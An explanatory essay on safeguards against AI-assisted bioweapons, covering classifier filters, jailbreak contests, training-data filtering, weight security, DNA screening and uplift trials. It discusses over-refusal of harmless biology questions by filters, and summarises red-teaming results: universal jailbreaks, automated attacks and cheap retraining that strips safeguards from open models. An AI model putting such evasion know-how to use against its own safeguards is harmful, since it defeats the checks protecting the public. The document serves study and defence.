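The better-known figures come from a different version of the system and a different kind of test. The researchers built an improved system to block chemical-weapons content and attacked it with machine-generated prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account on the company's website, gives the results for 10,000 of these prompts. Adding the classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent, with refusal training alone, to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal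 rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

Neither 86 nor 4.4 percent is a real attacker's chance of success. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training, so they tested only attacks already known to work on an unprotected model. On a sample of prompts from the human contest, attacks on a model with refusal training succeeded only about 14 percent of the time, and adding both classifiers cut this to 0.5 percent. The success rate without the classifiers depends heavily on the choice of attacks, but in both cases the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The grader looked for overlap with an unguarded model's answers, and nobody tried to carry out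 the instructions, so the tests can't show whether a successful jailbreak would have led to a working weapon. The improved system also refused harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often than its overall average suggests.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. None cleared all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

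These participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, and Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week. But a serious attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

### A cheaper second generation

Further testing exposed a weakness in the first classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions and those answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. Paid testers found 13 of these jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against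 the new one, so the rate fell by slightly more than half. The new classifier cost 50 percent more to run.

The researchers reduced the computing needed by adding a first check called a probe. A model calculates many internal numbers as it produces each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score, which takes almost no extra computing. If the score is high, the software sends the whole exchange to the larger classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 percent and the classifier's at 45 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a case to a manager, and reports that it adds about 1 percent to computing.

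This arrangement can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms from the first check, a probe, because each one uses only a little extra computing. In the older system, a false alarm from either classifier meant the user got no answer.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, or one request in 2,000. This is the share of all queries flagged, including any that were dangerous, although Anthropic presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. It is also an average over all Claude users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, so a working chemist would probably have more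 than one request in 2,000 flagged.

Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the complete system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and nobody found one that answered all eight questions in enough detail. These results don't quite show that the final system is harder to break than the earlier version, which used a small classifier instead of the probe. Testers had found 5 high-risk jailbreaks of that version in 569,000 attempts, a rate that would produce one or two in 198,000. There is much stronger evidence that the final system uses less computation than that it is harder to break. Experts working outside the reward programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

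### Tests by outsiders

All of these numbers come from a company that sells the product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a partial check, and developers sometimes give it access that a criminal would be unlikely to have. To help the institute test biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse.

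The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though they found some way past every system they tried. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, the speaker said that one model resisted jailbreaking for about five hours on biological misuse but only about ten minutes in other harmful categories. A customer or regulator can therefore infer little about the rest of the service from a good result on biological misuse. The speaker credited the gains to developers' effort and investment rather than to models becoming more capable.

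In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and against one of OpenAI's filters. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

Developers act on such findings. Anthropic reports that a jailbreak found by government testers led it to rethink the design of its safeguards as well as fix the fault. After outside researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and the model was temporarily off the market, Anthropic brought it back with a classifier that it said stopped that attack more than 99 percent of the time, according to the trade publication CybersecAsia.

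In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques on each model, 1,000 picked at random and 500 put together by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five fields of misuse. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that finding one by random search would cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

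The tests left out techniques that adjust to a model's responses, which can be more powerful, so the clean results show only that two models resisted a sample of the techniques already in circulation. The other two results are harder to dismiss. A company that hosts a model can supervise it closely, but it still has to pay for the safeguards and accept some false refusals. Timm and colleagues also point out that a person turned away by one service can try another.

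Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, has fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reports no sign of a jailbreak of critical severity, though it does not say that there were no jailbreaks.

### Slow, costly and detectable

When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in 2025, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks. It aimed to make them harder to find, detect them in use and improve the defences each time. It wanted to stop long projects in which a user must come back for help repeatedly, rather than to withhold single facts that anyone can look up or block every trick that works on an occasional question. Each return takes effort and gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse. Supporters of structured access therefore accept a system that makes misuse slow, laborious and detectable, even if it cannot make it impossible.

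Sharma, Tong and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a simplified model. Suppose a project has N steps and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, roughly what their best tester achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed help with all of them is 0.6ᴺ, or about 8 percent for five steps and 0.6 percent for ten. This calculation overstates the protection, because an attacker can ask again after a refusal and a jailbreak that works for one step may well work for the next.

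Anthropic has also drafted a scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak rates higher if it gives attackers abilities that other tools do not, if it works on many tasks, and if it is easy to find and use. One that reveals only what ordinary security software already reveals rates zero. So the same jailbreak can become less serious over time, even if the model doesn't change, because other tools start to offer the same abilities.

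The NSABB's advice of November 2011 to withhold methods could have worked only if those methods stayed secret everywhere, since one leaked copy could have exposed them to every reader. When a classifier fails, by contrast, one user gets one answer, and the developer may be able to correct the fault before many others exploit it. A failure rate too high for keeping a secret may therefore be tolerable for running a service.

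The evidence is much better for "slow" and "costly" than for "detectable". The contests measured how long people took to get past the live filters, but not how often or how quickly offline monitors would catch someone whose jailbreak those filters had failed to stop.

The standard also assumes that serious harm takes many answers. The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic consulted thought this was true of most of the ways a model could help with weapons. The assumption is less safe in cybersecurity, where one answer might reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic's draft scale allows for this by letting staff raise a jailbreak's grade if a single output is dangerous enough. Once such an answer is delivered, the developer is in much the same position as a journal editor, because improving the filter can't recall it.

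## The case for putting the barrier somewhere other than the answer

A classifier has to recognise a dangerous request in any words, language or disguise a user chooses, and testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have found a way past every system they tried. Some researchers would therefore put the main barrier where rewording a request makes no difference: in the data a model learns from, around the file that holds its weights, or at the companies and laboratories that handle the materials for a weapon.

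### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Users can learn little from a model about a subject left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several versions of one language model from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that excluded certain biology. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

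To build the filter, the researchers had another language model list technical terms from some 24,000 documents on biology related to weapons. Software then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, and removed about 5 percent there. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

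The researchers measured the effect with an existing set of exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

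Because people can retrain an open-weight model, O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, using up to 305 million tokens of relevant text in 10,000 steps. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

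This barrier costs little to overcome, though. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the price of one such run at about $50 of rented computing for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part to get. The documents and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

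The missing data is easier to find for some specialised models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, although most of the decline was for a single family of viruses, and it hardly affected performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences, which are in public databases, restored almost all of the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

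Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering stronger by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

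Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by interrupting ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge of their 1-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. These effects are large, but it is uncertain how well they would carry over to weapons knowledge in a model many times the size.

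Any filter also involves a tradeoff between missing hazards and losing knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the example of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removes only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science articles because they contain some biology.

Some developers may therefore prefer to keep the hazardous text in the training data and control which parts of the model it changes. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject and arranged the training so that virology papers, for example, mainly changed the virology module. The developer can switch that module off for the public and on for a vetted virologist. In their tests, a model with a module switched off performed much like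 one that had never trained on the subject, and was about as hard to retrain on it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a less demanding method, training the model to associate hazardous answers with a special marker that is absent in normal use. The knowledge stays in the weights, so this method seems better suited to a hosted model than to an open one.

### When the user supplies what is missing

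All of these methods are much less effective if somebody gives the model the missing text. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, their filtered models answered well. An AI system that can search the web may find the missing text without the user's help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, treats this as a limit on every safeguard that relies on training alone.

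O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user in this position could have done the search themselves, so the model would provide little uplift. This is a good reply when the answer is one fact on one page, but it is less convincing when the model can find dozens of papers, reconcile their differences and explain them to a beginner.

A strong model may also use the ordinary biology it did learn to work out part of what was filtered out. Rathi and Radford raise a similar possibility, that very large models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. They think filtering would still be useful, because the model would have to reason at length before answering, which would give a classifier more text in which to detect the problem. The benefit then depends partly on having a classifier, and data filtering was supposed to reduce the reliance on classifiers.

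### Publication control before training

Models learn largely from published writing, so a developer who filters training data is reassessing papers that journals published years ago. One of the questions that O'Brien and colleagues used concerns the airborne spread of H5N1 between mammals, the subject of the manuscripts that the NSABB reviewed in 2011. Filtering harms science less than redaction would have, because researchers can still read the papers, but it is much cruder. The NSABB argued for weeks about two manuscripts, while the stricter filter discarded about one document in twelve for containing two words or phrases from a list.

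Decisions about publication now affect models as well as readers. If a journal withholds a paper's methods and nobody else posts them, later models cannot learn them from that paper. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar decision when they released their models and code but, out of caution, withheld the documents they had removed, which somebody would want for retraining.

The research organisation RAND has proposed doing this more widely. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's August 2026 report, wants tiers of access to the biological datasets most vulnerable to misuse, so that legitimate scientists could still use them. This would address the weakness that Maiwald and colleagues found, because cheap computing is no use for retraining without the data. But much biological data is already public, and restrictions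 could slow the medical research it was collected for. Tiers would probably work best for data that nobody has released yet.

### Withholding and guarding the weights

The second place for a barrier is the file of model weights. A developer that keeps this file private can maintain all the controls of a hosted service, and users cannot obtain the file by prompting the service. Releasing the file, like publishing a paper, is a single decision that the developer cannot reverse. The retraining experiments are the best evidence that this decision matters, since even the most durable safeguard in an open model may cost less than $100 to remove.

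The weakness of withholding weights is that other developers can still release theirs. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Smaller developers also catch up as training gets cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, which would cut a $100 million training cost to $100,000. Kembery warned that rules aimed at very large computing clusters would miss small models, but acknowledged that progress in shrinking models might stall. So withholding weights probably delays the spread of an ability, and other defences have to be ready when the delay ends.

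The developer also has to prevent theft. It can limit which employees and programs can access the file and watch for unusually large transfers, but a thief who succeeded could use the model as freely as if the developer had released it. Filtering the training data offers some protection if that happens, because a stolen copy would still lack the filtered material. Removable modules offer less, since a thief might well take them too.

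### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with information about a pathogen still has to obtain the biological material to produce it, and laboratories now often order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. These companies can compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who is buying. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a journal, a hosted model or an open one, and they do not depend on how anyone phrased a prompt.

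The practice rests on voluntary US guidance from 2010. The officials who drafted it had to work out what people were ordering and with what intent. Edward You, who represented the FBI during the drafting, recalls in his essay *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that they had more expertise on the first question and did much less about the second.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter national policy. According to Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), everyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. According to NTI, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders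 and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from some limited offline use. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

Like US research oversight generally, the policy depends on federal money, so privately funded buyers can still use a supplier that does not screen. A bipartisan Senate bill would extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. As of mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge this bill with a House bill and pass the result.

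The proposal has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces a June open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have something to gain from such rules, since the work falls mainly on DNA suppliers and their customers. That is not a reason to reject the rules, and the signers include leaders of the manufacturers that would have to do the work.

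Britain relies on voluntary screening for now, under the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (October 2024). Ministers have since considered making screening compulsory, possibly by amending existing laws, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

Screening practice in the European Union is uneven. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and purchasing, and mandatory EU-wide rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

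Screening seems cheap relative to the harm it might prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That figure depends on a guess about how many attacks would otherwise happen, so it is better evidence of modest costs than of the exact size of the benefits.

Screening software can also miss dangerous orders. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most systems compare orders with known threats, which becomes less reliable when AI helps design the sequence. The *Science* paper whose sensitive data IBBIS now guards exposed such a gap, and its authors helped to patch it. DNA suppliers therefore have to keep updating their filters, much as AI developers do.

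### Accidents as well as attacks

Most of these measures assume an attacker. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that officials should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratories have long had accidents, in legitimate research as well as in weapons programmes. If AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, the total number of accidents may rise even if nobody intends harm.

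GovAI is particularly concerned about people in a "gray zone", such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous material without proper safety systems. A filter designed to detect malice might let their requests through because they mean no harm. The Congressional Research Service mentions a related case. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

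GovAI's first recommendation is that people should have to show that their laboratory meets biosafety standards before they get access to an AI model with high-risk biological abilities. GovAI also wants a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, and attention to biosafety from insurers, funders and investors. Its fourth priority is containment rules for "self-driving" laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human involvement. These rules would include conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

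Ordinary safety measures can also make deliberate misuse harder. Containment and safety training make it easier to notice someone working outside the rules, and controls on dangerous materials limit who can take them. But laboratory accidents, though frequent, are usually less serious than a deliberate attack could be, and a hostile government can run its own laboratories. GovAI therefore treats biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence, not a replacement for security measures.

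### Why defenders of filtering still want filters

Defenders of filtering can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion that filters should matter less. None of the alternatives works perfectly, so they see no reason to demand that filters do. Retraining can restore knowledge that a model lacks, another developer can release a similar model, and a DNA order can go to a company that does not screen. Developers' own proposals already combine the approaches. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for governments, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, pairs duties on AI companies with measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats.

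The arithmetic of layers is attractive. If an attacker has to get past three barriers that fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the chance that one barrier fails. Three mediocre barriers that each fail 30 percent of the time would together let through fewer than 3 percent of attempts. In practice the failures are not independent, since an attacker with the skill to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking covered the main weakness of data filtering, by stopping models from using hazardous text in the request, but that no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied text. Layers help, but by less than the formula suggests.

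They also help against different people. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the RAND report that Guerra led, which sorts possible attackers into six types and proposes nine overlapping defences. Denying information and materials may be enough to stop a person with little training, but it would mostly fail against a state, which other governments would have to deter. RAND also recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, because a blocked request and a strange DNA order may each seem insignificant until somebody connects them. A developer that stopped monitoring answers would have no warning signs to share.

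The strongest reason to keep filters may be that the other barriers are much weaker outside biology. An attacker can break into a computer network without DNA or a laboratory, so no supplier can screen the order. Training data is also harder to separate into safe and dangerous material, because a programmer who repairs a security flaw needs to understand it about as well as the person who exploits it. Roland and colleagues did isolate knowledge from cybersecurity papers in a removable module, but a model that is good at writing and checking code may find flaws without having read about them. Cybersecurity therefore has to rely mainly on control over the weights and the answers.

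## The case that restricting answers prevents little, and the evidence on uplift

Filtering answers, leaving text out of training data and guarding a model's weights are worthwhile only if an unrestricted model would help somebody do serious harm. Sceptics doubt that it would, at least in biology. They can accept that models contain a lot of information about dangerous subjects, but they question uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with other sources.

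### What the sceptics argue

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the case. It describes a biological attack as a chain of stages in which someone has to form the intention, settle on an idea, find the data, turn it into a living agent, grow and test the agent, and release it. A language model helps mainly with information and planning, which come early. The later stages take materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so someone with better information could still fail at any of them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

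Much of the information is already public. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. Peppin and colleagues therefore think studies should compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The earliest study did not make this comparison. In it, a few small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible.

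Later studies compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had the internet alone. In RAND's study of 45 participants, plans written with a model did not score significantly higher than the others. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. These results give the sceptics limited support, because a small study can easily miss a real effect and the participants only wrote plans.

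Peppin and colleagues acknowledged the small samples. They called biological harm from AI a future rather than an immediate risk, and wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible". They mainly objected that governments and companies were basing policy on threat models nobody had tested properly. Some worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, but others came from universities and an independent research institute.

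A filter on biology questions slows down doctors, students and researchers as well as attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one revision in August cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Restrictions also let a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, finds it uncomfortable that they make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. That objection would apply even if uplift were large, but such power is harder to justify if the restrictions prevent little.

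By 2025 models had become very good at written biology tests, so the sceptics' argument needed updating. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Sceptics can accept this and still argue that such tests overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

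### Having the knowledge and being able to use it

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a useful way to test the claim that information is harmless once it is public. They wrote soon after OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and wanted to know when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Their questions about attackers are whether they would have the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it.

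Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the possibility that attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published. They might discover it themselves or get it from one another, and the likelier this is, the less difference publication makes. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both excuses because everyone in a field could use them. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

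Shevlane and Dafoe call attackers' ability to use the research "absorption and application capacity". It covers whether attackers would read and understand the research, how much more knowledge, money and equipment they would need, and whether they could use knowledge meant for defence to improve an attack.

These considerations suggest that publication helps people of middling ability most. Beginners can't use the research, and the most capable attackers could have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Its position depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps people who are already skilled, while finished code can help people with very little skill.

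Defenders can also gain from publication if a remedy exists and is easy to spread. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Publishing a flaw therefore favours defenders more often in software than in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the medical, economic and scientific benefits of openness, so their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to restrict something.

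The same distinction was drawn for publications, but it also helps explain what a chatbot changes. A model trained on public text adds little to counterfactual possession, because a determined person could have found each fact elsewhere. It can help much more with absorption. Scientists write papers for other specialists, and a paper stays the same whoever reads it. A student who doesn't know a term, has different equipment or gets a failed result has to look for help elsewhere. A model can explain the term at the student's level, fill in a step the paper omits, and suggest what went wrong, as often as the student asks.

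In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this could extend the Goldilocks zone to people with less skill. "It's already published" is therefore a better defence of a paper that repeats known methods than of an answer that teaches somebody to use them. Sceptics can still reply that an answer is only text, and that people learn laboratory work by doing it. Researchers can test this objection by giving beginners access to a laboratory and an AI model.

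### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

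The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three, the core tasks, together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The group with models could use any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

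Four people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five people without them. The risk ratio, which compares the two success rates, was

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that models made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

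The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence that there was no effect.

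Some of the other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, of whom 55.3 percent succeeded. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the main result.

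The trial also suggests why good test scores did not lead to more success. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the details of DNA assembly wrong, and beginners had trouble spotting the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show careful technique. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models lost some confidence in them, while people without access became more confident that models would have helped.

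These findings fit the sceptics' view that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, but another does not. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Some laboratory skills may be a lower barrier than the sceptics assume, with or without AI.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and more restrictive in others. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But a determined person could spend more than eight weeks on a real attempt and get better at using the models. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

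Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The trial cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it ran. The results of a careful laboratory trial will therefore usually apply to models that developers have already replaced.

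Even a large effect on laboratory skill might not increase danger by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found fivefold uplift. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgment, but it suggests that they expected the risk of an outbreak to rise much less than laboratory skill.

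### Computer tasks and written plans

Language models may help novices substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The review cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks.

AI agents can also do some of this digital work. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the leading models consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity. Such agents could reduce how much their users have to understand, although someone would still have to do the physical work.

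*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the largest planning study. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another used only ordinary internet tools, and a third used those tools first and revised its plans with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

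Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. By this standard, the model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

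The graders rated the instruction in 19 percent of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level or better, yet those plans showed no material uplift. A model can evidently give expert advice without making a beginner's plan much better. But the standard was strict, because Gupta and colleagues would have recorded no material uplift if the model had helped people write new plans but not improve old ones. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans, so the grades are predictions of how well they would have worked.

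Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller planning trial that instead compared novices using Beam, the company's new model, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing one. Reflection wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the risk. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

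Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable for a single release decision, but it can hide a trend. Suppose each new model makes success at a task 20 percent more likely than the previous one did. No single release looks alarming, but after four releases success is about twice as likely (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to avoid a similar excuse, that somebody else would publish anyway. Comparing each model with internet access alone, as Peppin and colleagues recommend, would show the cumulative change, as long as the internet-only group has no access to AI.

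### Experts may gain more than novices

Experts can get more out of a model than beginners can, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, and found that testers with more expertise could draw more capability out of it.

In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist had produced better and more feasible strategies than any of the teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

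Anthropic thinks the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise is suggestive, but if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how they would have done without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate.

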